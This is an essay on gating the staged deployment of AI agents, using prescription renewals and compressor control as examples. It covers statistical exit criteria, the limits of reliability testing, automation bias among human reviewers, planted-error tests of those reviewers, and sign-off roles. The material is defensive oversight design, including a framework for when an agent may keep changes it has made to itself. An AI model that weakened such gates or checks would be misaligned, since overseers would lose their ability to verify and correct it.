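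Besides counting successful real start-ups, engineers can have the simulator predict temperatures, pressures and the distance from surge before each one, then compare the predictions with the measurements. A simulator that has correctly predicted four start-ups deserves more trust than one fitted to them afterwards. Engineers can also count near misses and operator interventions. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, discuss such "leading indicators" for self-driving cars, where the major concern is how they relate to actual accidents. Four start-ups in which the compressor stayed well clear of surge are encouraging, but they don't establish how often it will surge.

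### Why average agreement misleads

A project report often gives the committee a single figure, such as 98 per cent agreement with the doctors. This average can hide what the committee most needs to know, even after experts have determined which disagreements were the AI's mistakes.

Errors differ in severity. Suppose two systems each make 20 errors in 1,000 prescription renewals, so both are right 98 per cent of the time. The first asks for 20 unnecessary blood tests, while the second asks for 15 and renews five drugs that have become dangerous for the patient. If a minor error counts as 1 and a serious error as 100, the first system scores 20 and the second 515.

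The weights are judgements, so the clinic should set them before it sees the results. Even then, a weighted total is a flawed exit criterion, because a team could offset a dangerous error by eliminating 100 harmless ones. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) presents a statistical framework for deciding when an agent may keep changes it has made to itself. The framework avoids this trade by making certain checks mandatory, so no task score can make up for failing one. A clinic could use the weighted score to compare versions and set a separate limit for serious errors.

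To apply either rule, the team needs a record of what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad studied records that show that software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A record that says only "AI and doctor disagreed" has the same problem, and should at least include which answer was wrong and what could have happened to the patient.

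Cases also differ in difficulty. Suppose the AI is right on 99 per cent of routine renewals and 80 per cent of complicated ones. It would score 97.1 per cent overall at a clinic where one request in ten is complicated, but 93.3 per cent at a clinic where three in ten are. A team could also raise the score by adding easy requests to the sample, without improving the system.

Setting a minimum number of cases for each subgroup prevents a large total from hiding thin evidence about a small group. Of 1,250 clean cases, 25 might involve warfarin, a blood thinner that needs close monitoring. The upper limit on the error rate is 0.24 per cent for the whole sample but 11 per cent for warfarin. Lowering the warfarin limit to 1 per cent takes 299 clean warfarin cases, or about 15,000 ordinary requests. The team can instead select extra warfarin cases, or keep warfarin at an earlier stage while other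 drugs move on.

Finally, a concordance target has to allow for disagreement between doctors. If two doctors who review the same requests agree on 92 per cent of them, an exit criterion of 98 per cent concordance with one doctor would reward an AI for copying that doctor's habits. The team should first measure how often doctors agree with each other, and how much agreement would arise by chance. If doctors approve 95 per cent of requests, a system that approves everything agrees with them 95 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance and gives this system a score of zero.

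### Comparing the system with the staff

Human reviewers make mistakes too, so a gate can require the AI's error rate to be acceptably close to theirs rather than zero. This is a non-inferiority test. The organisation first chooses a margin, which is the largest increase in error rate it would accept. The AI passes only if the upper confidence limit on the increase is below that margin.

Suppose the clinic accepts an AI error rate, counting errors of all kinds, up to one percentage point higher than its doctors'. Experts judge the AI's and the doctors' answers to the same 2,000 requests. In 60 cases only the AI is wrong, and in 50 only the doctor is wrong. Cases in which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference in error rates, which is 10 in 2,000, or half a percentage point. The 95 per cent upper limit on that difference is about 1.4 points, so the AI fails because the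 limit is above the one point the clinic accepts.

An ordinary significance test on the same data would find no significant difference between AI and doctor. Small studies often miss real differences, so a team that reported this result as success would be claiming more than the test had shown. In a non-inferiority test, a small sample makes it harder for the AI to pass. With 8,000 requests and the same proportions, the upper limit would fall to about 0.9 points and the AI would pass.

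The margin also needs a fixed reference. If the team compares each new version only with the previous one, five updates that each lose almost a point could together lose almost five points. Lonkar's framework compares protected capabilities with a fixed reference version and requires a separate test whenever someone replaces that reference. Its mathematical guarantees depend on fresh samples and a sound scoring procedure. Lonkar tested the framework on simulated statistics, not on a working agent.

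Non-inferiority tests work better for common errors than for serious ones. If doctors make a serious error once in 2,000 renewals, neither they nor the AI might make one during the test, and comparing them would then reveal little. The rule of three still gives a usable upper limit on the AI's rate of serious errors.

### Checking until the system passes

The bound for a clean record assumes that the team planned one test and accepted the result. But a team may find a serious error, adjust the system's instructions and start a new count. A system with a true serious error rate of 1.2 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 250 cases without a serious error. If the adjustments don't help, the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is about 40 per cent.

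A criterion of "250 clean cases in a row" is worse without a deadline, because any system that is sometimes right will eventually meet it. A system with an error rate of 1.2 per cent would take about 1,600 cases on average, which a large clinic might collect within a month.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and make each one stricter. A team that allows itself five attempts can run each at 99 per cent confidence, which limits the total chance of a false pass to at most 5 per cent. Each attempt then needs about 385 clean cases instead of 250 to support the same limit. Lonkar also points to confidence sequences, which are statistical limits that stay valid however often someone looks at the data.

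Lonkar also requires the team to freeze a version before drawing the cases that will test it. If a result from those cases leads the team to change the system, the changed version needs new test cases, though developers can still use the old ones to find faults. In a clinic, developers should therefore not see the final test cases until the analysis is complete.

A gate protocol can allow only one check that might open the gate, but any number that might end the run. The team should look for serious errors every day, because stopping early when patients could be at risk doesn't make a bad system more likely to pass.

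### Can testing show that failures are very rare?

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Civil aviation required that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But if an observer has no prior knowledge of a system, a period of operation without failure gives only an even chance that the system will run for the same period again. Showing that a system will probably last a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

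Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by calculating test times. For a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission, 10,000 copies running side by side would take about 114 years to produce the first expected failure. Finding and fixing faults is not a shortcut, because testing usually reveals the frequent faults first, and each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini present data from a command and control system in which the accumulated test time after 40 failures was 22 times the mean time to failure estimated at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, so a long clean record from before the repair no longer establishes how reliable the system is.

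Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test quickly. For a system with one input a month and a test time of a tenth of a second, the expected testing time fell to 16 days. They also noted that a test must determine whether each answer is correct, which would slow the testing of prescription renewals. Software could process 30,000 archived requests overnight, but experts spending five minutes on each answer would need 2,500 hours to judge them, more than one person's working year.

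In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. They rejected the fixed ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that some people attach to this argument when they cite it. The earlier paper did report a British nuclear guideline under which safety-critical software was never credited with a failure probability below one in 10,000, and engineers made up the difference with separate safety equipment. A gas plant's safety instrumented system does the same for an AI in the control layer. A clinic can do something similar with fixed rules that block listed drug interactions, whatever the AI proposes.

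#### A more modest claim

The reply to the classic argument is that an organisation about to start a limited phase only has to show that the phase is likely to pass without serious error, not that the system will be safe for its whole working life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) illustrates this with a new type of aircraft. Certification can support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet, even though it can't establish that the type will be safe over tens of millions of flights. Those months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet.

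If there is no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the probability that the next m cases will all be clean, after n clean cases, at n/(n + m). After 1,250 clean renewals, there is a 90 per cent chance that the next 139 will all be clean, but only a 50 per cent chance that the next 1,250 will be. Requiring 90 per cent confidence would limit each phase to a ninth of the length of the whole record before it, which would make expansion very slow.

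Prior evidence speeds it up because, in the simplest version of the formula, it counts as additional clean cases. If the organisation could justify treating that evidence as equivalent to 10,000 cases, the chance of completing another 1,250 cleanly would rise from 50 to 90 per cent. The evidence might include good results at similar clinics and tests of the rules that limit what the AI can do. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and a supplier's good reputation is not enough to justify adding 10,000 cases.

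Bishop and colleagues try to constrain such beliefs with conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires an assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify all those numbers. The conservative version requires only a partial statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below some value. It then calculates the worst conclusion consistent with that statement and the observed record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives such worst-case probabilities for future failure-free operation.

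Prior confidence in a system can greatly reduce the testing required, but the reduction may still not be enough. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers. This figure essentially follows from the rule of three. Bishop and colleagues cite a conservative Bayesian analysis that reduces the distance to 69 million miles, but only if the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. They therefore propose supporting a claim about a limited period, such as a 90 per cent probability of no accidents in the next year, and controlling how quickly the fleet grows.

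Evidence from one setting can also support a claim about another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer adverse scenarios. The assessor starts with 80 per cent confidence. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, the conservative confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9 per cent, and more old scenarios would add little. Similarly, if a renewal system moves to a new clinic, its record at the old one might add some confidence, but it couldn't replace local cases.

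Staged exposure puts people in the early phases at a risk whose size nobody yet knows, and no formula removes that problem. A phase without incidents may simply have been too short to reveal a fault. The case for staged exposure is therefore stronger for supervised mode, in which a doctor can intercept a bad draft, than for autonomous mode. The unknown risk is also a reason to gather as much evidence as possible in shadow mode.

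### A sample set of exit criteria

No widely accepted standard exists for deciding when an agent has had enough testing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes current thresholds as project-specific judgements. One starting point, from the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), is that a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful. The criteria below illustrate this for a renewal system at one clinic. Experts judge every case without knowing which answer came from the AI.

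| Criterion | To leave shadow mode | To leave supervised mode |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the claim | Adults renewing listed blood-pressure drugs; one frozen version | The same, with unchanged doses only |
| Serious errors | None in 300 random cases (limit 1%) | None in 3,000 random cases (limit 0.1%) |
| All errors, compared with staff | Upper limit on the difference below 3 percentage points | Below 1 percentage point |
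| Each named subgroup | At least 60 cases, none with a serious error (limit 5%) | At least 300 cases, none with a serious error (limit 1%) |
| Deliberately difficult requests | 50 requests, 10 runs each, no serious error | 50 new requests, same rule |
| Coverage | A proposal or an escalation for 99% of eligible requests | The same |
| Second attempt after a failure | One, with 460 new clean cases | One, with 4,600 new clean cases |
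| Size of the next phase | Every renewal needs a doctor's approval | 300 renewals without prior approval, then a review |

The cap of 300 comes from the formula for a limited phase. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, and with no credit for prior evidence, the chance of 300 more without one is about 91 per cent. A clinic that finds a 9 per cent chance of at least one serious error too high can lower the cap or collect more cases first. To compare the AI with staff in supervised mode, a pharmacist or doctor has to decide on a sample of requests before seeing the AI's draft.

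Strict criteria also reject some good systems. A system with a true serious error rate of one in 10,000 would fail the 3,000-case criterion about 26 per cent of the time, so the table allows a second attempt. The second attempt requires more cases because it uses a 99 per cent confidence level.

For a compressor, the random cases would be separate operating situations rather than minutes of data, and the plant would have too few start-ups to fill the row for serious errors. The operator could let the AI adjust speed during steady running but keep it out of start-ups. Before extending it to start-ups, the engineers would need clean simulated start-ups across a list of faults agreed beforehand, and accurate predictions of each real one. They would also have to record how much they doubt the simulator. If that doubt is 5 per cent, their doubt about the start-up claim can't be lower than 5 per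 cent.

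## When does human supervision catch errors, and when does it fail?

The exit criteria above mostly test the AI, but in supervised mode a patient's safety also depends on whoever approves the drafts. If the AI makes a serious error in 1 per cent of drafts and the doctor catches 90 per cent of those errors, one renewal in 1,000 is approved with a serious error. If she catches half, five in 1,000 are. A clinic can't tell from the AI's record what share of errors its own doctors will catch.

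### Four kinds of review

People use "human oversight" for arrangements that differ a good deal in timing and coverage.

| Kind of review | What it can prevent | What it can only discover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | Errors the reviewer recognises in the draft | Errors that come to light after a mistaken approval | Requests for which the AI produced no draft |
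| Review of every case afterwards | Further harm, if someone can still reverse the action | Errors that have already taken effect | Requests on which the AI never acted |
| Review of a sample | Repeats of a fault found in the sample | Errors in the sampled cases | Every case outside the sample |
| Review of escalated cases only | Errors in the cases the AI escalates | Earlier errors that an escalated case happens to reveal | Errors in the cases the AI handles alone |

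If a doctor has to approve the renewal draft for the patient whose potassium test is 14 months old, she can reject it before it reaches the pharmacy. If she reviews the day's renewals that evening, she can still order the test and phone the pharmacy, but the patient may already have the tablets. Later review therefore suits reversible actions, such as a request for a missing document.

Sampling finds common faults sooner than rare ones. At 1,000 renewals a day, a fault that affects 2 per cent of them produces 20 bad renewals a day, and a 5 per cent sample will catch one on average. A fault that affects one renewal in 1,000 would take about 20 days to turn up in the sample, and by then about 20 patients would have received a bad renewal.

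If doctors review only the cases an AI escalates, they miss any errors it doesn't escalate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the AI escalates eight of those and 5 per cent of the correct ones. The doctors review about 58 cases and never see the other two errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checking in the American food assistance programme. Even when the simulated AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, raised the number to 27.

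All four arrangements work only if the reviewer recognises the error, and missing information is harder to recognise than wrong information. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that a lawyer can check a false citation against the record, but has to redo the research to find a precedent that the AI left out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI reviewers. Together the systems caught 93 and missed seven, all of them omissions. A doctor can compare a wrong dose with the previous prescription, but a draft that fails to mention a new kidney diagnosis looks complete. To catch the omission, she has to open the patient's record, which is much of the work the clinic hoped to save.

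### What doctors do with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in an AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were given error-free recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted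 the model.

The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that these doctors did worse than they would have alone. Some of the 14 points may reflect good advice that the second group didn't get. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level without AI.

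In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 simulated consultations on difficult cases. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but doctors could see them only in those assigned to AI support. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who didn't see it. This means that much of the agreement with wrong suggestions came from mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Overall, doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with AI support and 62.3 per cent without it. The study lists the assistant's maker among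 its affiliations, and doctors in the comparison group could not use their normal reference sources.

The closest pharmacy experiment is in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with a reference image, 100 times with AI advice and 100 times without. Half of them saw only whether the AI found a match, and the other half also saw its level of confidence. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

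| Situation | No AI | AI advice only | AI advice with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The second row describes the most dangerous situation but has the least data. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, which makes 30 decisions per group, so the gap between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent is only two decisions. The last row is based on 16 cases per pharmacist and is stronger evidence that wrong advice changes what pharmacists do, in this case by making them reject correct drugs.

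*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that warnings help. The study gave 72 physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, again with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

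Such warnings can be false alarms, and how much that matters depends on how common errors are. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) used five additional models to warn when an AI's reading of a brain scan was doubtful. The warnings were consistently useful when the AI had reported a bleed. When it had reported none and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the gains. Routine prescription renewals are probably like the second case, because most of them are safe.

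Older experiments found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of electronic prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9 per cent when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable.

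Some evidence suggests that people do not always defer to AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to check the advice. In a clinical trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received an AI's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a few dangerous errors among many ordinary notes would be hard to detect this way.

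### Alarm overload in control rooms

Experiments that give wrong AI advice to control-room operators are harder to find. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant in which one group received an AI's suggestions about the cause of a fault and the procedure to follow, and another group did not. This comparison measures the effect of having advice but doesn't show what happens when the advice is wrong.

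According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a common guideline is one or two alarms per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. An industry consortium asked Louisiana State University to test such limits. The trade magazine Control Design reports that students performed equally well at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but alarms began to queue at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, a study of simulated pipeline control, also found a significant difference between 20 alarms and every lower rate. It recommends no more than one alarm a minute, on a display that groups alarms by category instead of listing them by time.

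Alarm rates during real disturbances can be far higher than that. The flood scenarios in Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, or about one every five and a half seconds.

An AI proposal that waits for confirmation makes a similar demand on the operator's attention. One proposed change to the compressor's speed every ten minutes would hardly matter on a quiet day. During a disturbance, the same proposals would arrive among dozens of alarms, and the AI's inputs would also be unusual. Average monthly workload would not reveal this problem. The plant could set an alarm rate above which the AI withholds its proposals and the compressor stays under ordinary control.

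### How much review fits into a day

Suppose the renewal system drafts 1,000 renewals a day and each takes three minutes to review. That is 50 hours of review a day. If one person can do this work with full attention for six hours a day, the clinic needs nine reviewers. Three minutes is a modest estimate. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites simulations in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft.

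At 90 seconds per review, the work takes 25 hours and five reviewers are enough. A doctor with three minutes can open the record, find the last blood test and look for new drugs, but with 90 seconds she may only have time to read the draft and confirm that it looks plausible. The system records her approval the same way in both cases.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how error detection depends on the number of lookups, though its reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked drafts for a single wrong financial figure. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them with nine lookups. Human reviewers may be better or worse at choosing what to check, but they also can't find an error in a record they haven't opened.

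Understaffing can also be hard to see. With 40 reviewer-hours a day instead of 50, reviewers who spend three minutes on each case finish 800 and leave 200 undone, and managers will soon notice the growing backlog. If the reviewers speed up to 2.4 minutes per case, there is no backlog to reveal the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that overloaded institutions tend to keep approving cases at the usual rate while their examination of each one becomes a formality. The paper offers reasoning rather than measurements, but the arithmetic suggests why this could happen.

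A clinic short of reviewers can review fewer cases instead of spending less time on each. In about 28 hours, reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 300 higher-risk renewals and on each of a random 5 per cent of the other 700. The remaining 665 would go out unreviewed, so the clinic could do this only if the lower-risk group had passed the gate to autonomous mode. The clinic would at least know which renewals nobody had checked.

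### Testing the reviewers

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. For prescriptions, the team adds drafts with known mistakes to the queue at random. The software holds each one so that a mistaken approval can't reach the pharmacy, then replaces it with the correct draft once the reviewer has decided. At an LNG facility, the team should run this test in the training simulator, because putting a wrong compressor setting into the live system is too dangerous.

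*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which senior radiologists found 89.3 per cent of the errors planted in a set of 200 radiology reports, and less senior doctors found 80 per cent. Risk assessments for process plants often assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, sometimes without any data from the plant being assessed. A clinic or plant should measure its own error rate if it can, rather than rely on figures like these.

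The test needs enough planted errors to give a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 48 of 60, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 88 per cent. The errors should include omissions, since a test made up only of wrong doses would overstate how many errors reviewers catch. They should also be rare, because people who see errors often may become more watchful than they would be with a system that is nearly always right. In one group of the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations were wrong. One planted error in every 200 drafts would give the clinic five a day, or 100 in a month of 20 working days.

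Planted errors can include only mistakes the team thought of. To find others, a second reviewer can decide on a sample of real requests without seeing the AI's draft or the first reviewer's decision. Hiding the draft is important because two doctors who read the same persuasive draft may both miss its error. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites flight-simulator research in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. In the same research, holding people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias, as did telling them about it and encouraging them to verify.

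The first reviewer can also decide before seeing the AI's answer, as the trainees do in the Toronto protocol. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends counting how often the AI then turns a right answer into a wrong one and how often it corrects a mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made both counts for experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the advice moved them across a threshold from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

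The balance was much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where eight pathologists read the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Of 5,264 assisted readings, 477 were right where the unaided reading had been wrong, and only 32 were less accurate. But the AI's prediction was wrong in just 120 readings, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. In 12 of these, a pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and was less accurate as a result. That is 0.2 per cent of all readings but a tenth of those in which the AI was wrong, and the second figure is more relevant for judging a supervisor.

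It is less clear whether staff should always decide first. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 laypeople to judge three criminal cases with help from a supposed AI that was wrong about the last. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgement. But *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of professionals with conflicting results. Physicians were more accurate when they saw the advice after making their own diagnosis, whereas veterinary radiologists did better seeing it first, because they rarely changed an answer they had already given. Deciding first also takes longer, which is another reason to require it only for a sample.

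Review times are easy to record and useful as a warning. If a doctor approves complicated renewals in eight seconds without opening the laboratory results, she hasn't checked the renewals. A long review is weaker evidence of checking, since she may have been on the telephone.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of drafts that reviewers reject or change. A fall from 6 per cent in January to 2 per cent in June could mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers are checking less carefully. The table shows both possibilities for 1,000 drafts, assuming that reviewers override only drafts that are wrong.

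| | Wrong drafts | Share caught | Overrides | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 75% | 60 | 20 |
| June, if the AI has improved | 27 | 75% | 20 | 7 |
| June, if reviewers check less | 80 | 25% | 20 | 60 |

The override rate is identical in the two June rows, but the number of uncaught errors differs by a factor of about nine. Planting errors would distinguish the two cases, because reviewers would still catch 75 per cent of them in one and 25 per cent in the other. Easier requests or a form that makes refusal tedious could also lower the override rate. High agreement between the AI and clinicians, like that reported by Doctronic, the company behind the renewal pilot in Utah, needs the same check if the clinicians saw the AI's answer first.

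Agudo and colleagues cite reports on RisCanvi, software used in Catalan prisons to predict reoffending. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although just 18 per cent of the inmates it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. The officials may have accepted its ratings blindly, but these figures aren't proof of that. "High risk" need not mean that reoffending is more likely than not, so the ratings of the 82 per cent who didn't reoffend were not all errors that an official should have spotted.

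### Could supervision be worse than the alternatives?

Critics of supervised mode can argue that it combines the weaknesses of human and machine. A doctor can approve a draft without opening the record, while a fixed rule that blocks every lisinopril renewal without a recent potassium test doesn't depend on anyone's attention. On this view, a clinic should either leave the whole task to people or automate a narrow part of it within strict limits.

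Some trials support the objection. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 physicians with and without access to a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who lacked it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved on conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone. The cases were written or simulated, and the model had all the available information, which it often would not have in a clinic.

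Reviewers also introduce errors when they change a draft that was right. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct, and f the share of right drafts that they spoil. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the AI's errors and spoil 0.5 per cent of its correct drafts, review reduces errors only when the AI is wrong in more than about 0.6 per cent of drafts. At an AI error rate of 1 per cent, review lowers the final rate to 0.7 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it raises the rate to about 0.5 per cent. This calculation counts all errors equally, though, and review may still be worthwhile even if reviewers spoil several good drafts for each dangerous one they stop.

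Supporters of supervision can reply that c and f depend on whether reviewers have enough time, can see information beyond the AI's summary and are free to refuse. In the experiment by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists could see the pills for themselves. They were right 91.3 per cent of the time alone, and 93.1 or 94.2 per cent of the time with advice from an AI that was right 79 per cent of the time. This shows that a reviewer with independent information and AI advice can do better than either the reviewer or the AI alone. But the researchers had deliberately lowered the AI's accuracy from about 98 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show that pharmacists would improve on the AI at its normal level.

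More explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for that information. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

How free a supervisor is to refuse an AI's proposal depends partly on the consequences of refusing. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a trial of automation bias, lists financial incentives for efficiency, time limits and fatigue among the pressures that could make the bias worse. If a clinic pays doctors by the number of approvals, or requires a written reason only for refusals, they will have a reason to approve when in doubt. A compressor operator who declines a pending change keeps the present speed, but a doctor who refuses a renewal may leave a patient without tablets. The doctor therefore needs a quick alternative, such as prescribing a short supply to last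 until the blood test comes back.

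## Who should sign off, and what makes a gate binding?

The people who sign at a gate are responsible for every case in the next stage, whereas a doctor who approves a renewal draft is responsible for one patient. They will never see most of those cases, so they have to rely on evidence that others collected, and hardly anyone is qualified to judge all of it. A doctor, for example, can tell whether a draft is usable but may not know whether the clinic's server runs the version that the experts tested.

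### What each signer vouches for

| Signer | Question the signature answers | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations or clinical lead | Can staff use the system safely on an ordinary working day? | A system with good answers goes live with too few reviewers |
| Safety engineer or patient-safety officer | What could cause serious harm, and what would stop it? | Nobody considers a failure that the test cases didn't include |
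| Technical owner | Is this exactly the version that passed? | The clinic tests one version and installs another |
| Legal or compliance officer | May the organisation let the system take this action? | The system makes sound decisions that it has no authority to make |
| Reviewer from outside the project | Does the evidence support the claim? | The team presents its fifth attempt as its first |

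The operations or clinical lead should come from the unit that will use the system, because a manager from elsewhere may not know that the night shift has one operator instead of three. Before signing, the lead counts the reviewers, finds out what staff will do when the system is down, and checks that they have time to refuse the system's proposals.

The safety signer starts from the possible harm and works back to its causes. For the compressor, the signer lists the ways a lower speed could end in surge and names the protection that would act in each case. Test reports often include little of this analysis. In open-source agent projects, only about 7 to 8 per cent of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar qualities, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. A renewal agent could pass hundreds of tests without showing what it does when the record system stops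 responding halfway through an order.

The technical owner can check that the clinic is running what it tested by comparing the hash of the installed files with the hash in the test report. A hash is a short code that software computes from a set of files, and changing a single character in the files changes the code. A clinic that rents its model can't see the model's files, so the owner has to rely on the provider's version name.

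The legal answer can change from stage to stage. A clinic may be free to prepare drafts for a doctor's signature but not to send renewals without one. One state agency's permission may not be enough either, as the dispute with Utah's Medical Licensing Board over the renewal pilot suggests. Legal answers can also be slow. In October 2024 an engineering firm asked the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US regulator of LNG plants, how its rules applied to pressure vessels and heat exchangers. PHMSA (2025) replied almost exactly a year later.

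The outside reviewer should not report to the project's manager or gain from the launch. The reviewer draws a fresh sample from the log and reads the recorded sequence of steps behind each of the agent's answers, because *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* warns that many failures are visible only there.

A small clinic won't have five specialists. One doctor could sign for both use and hazards, but whoever built or bought the system shouldn't also judge the evidence for it. Two clinics could review each other's evidence.

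### How hazardous plants approve a change

Hazardous plants have long had a formal procedure for approving changes. After accidents such as the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, US regulators wrote rules for managing the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. A PHMSA presentation sums up the aim as "keep it in the pipes". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote one set of rules to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency wrote another to protect the public and the environment.

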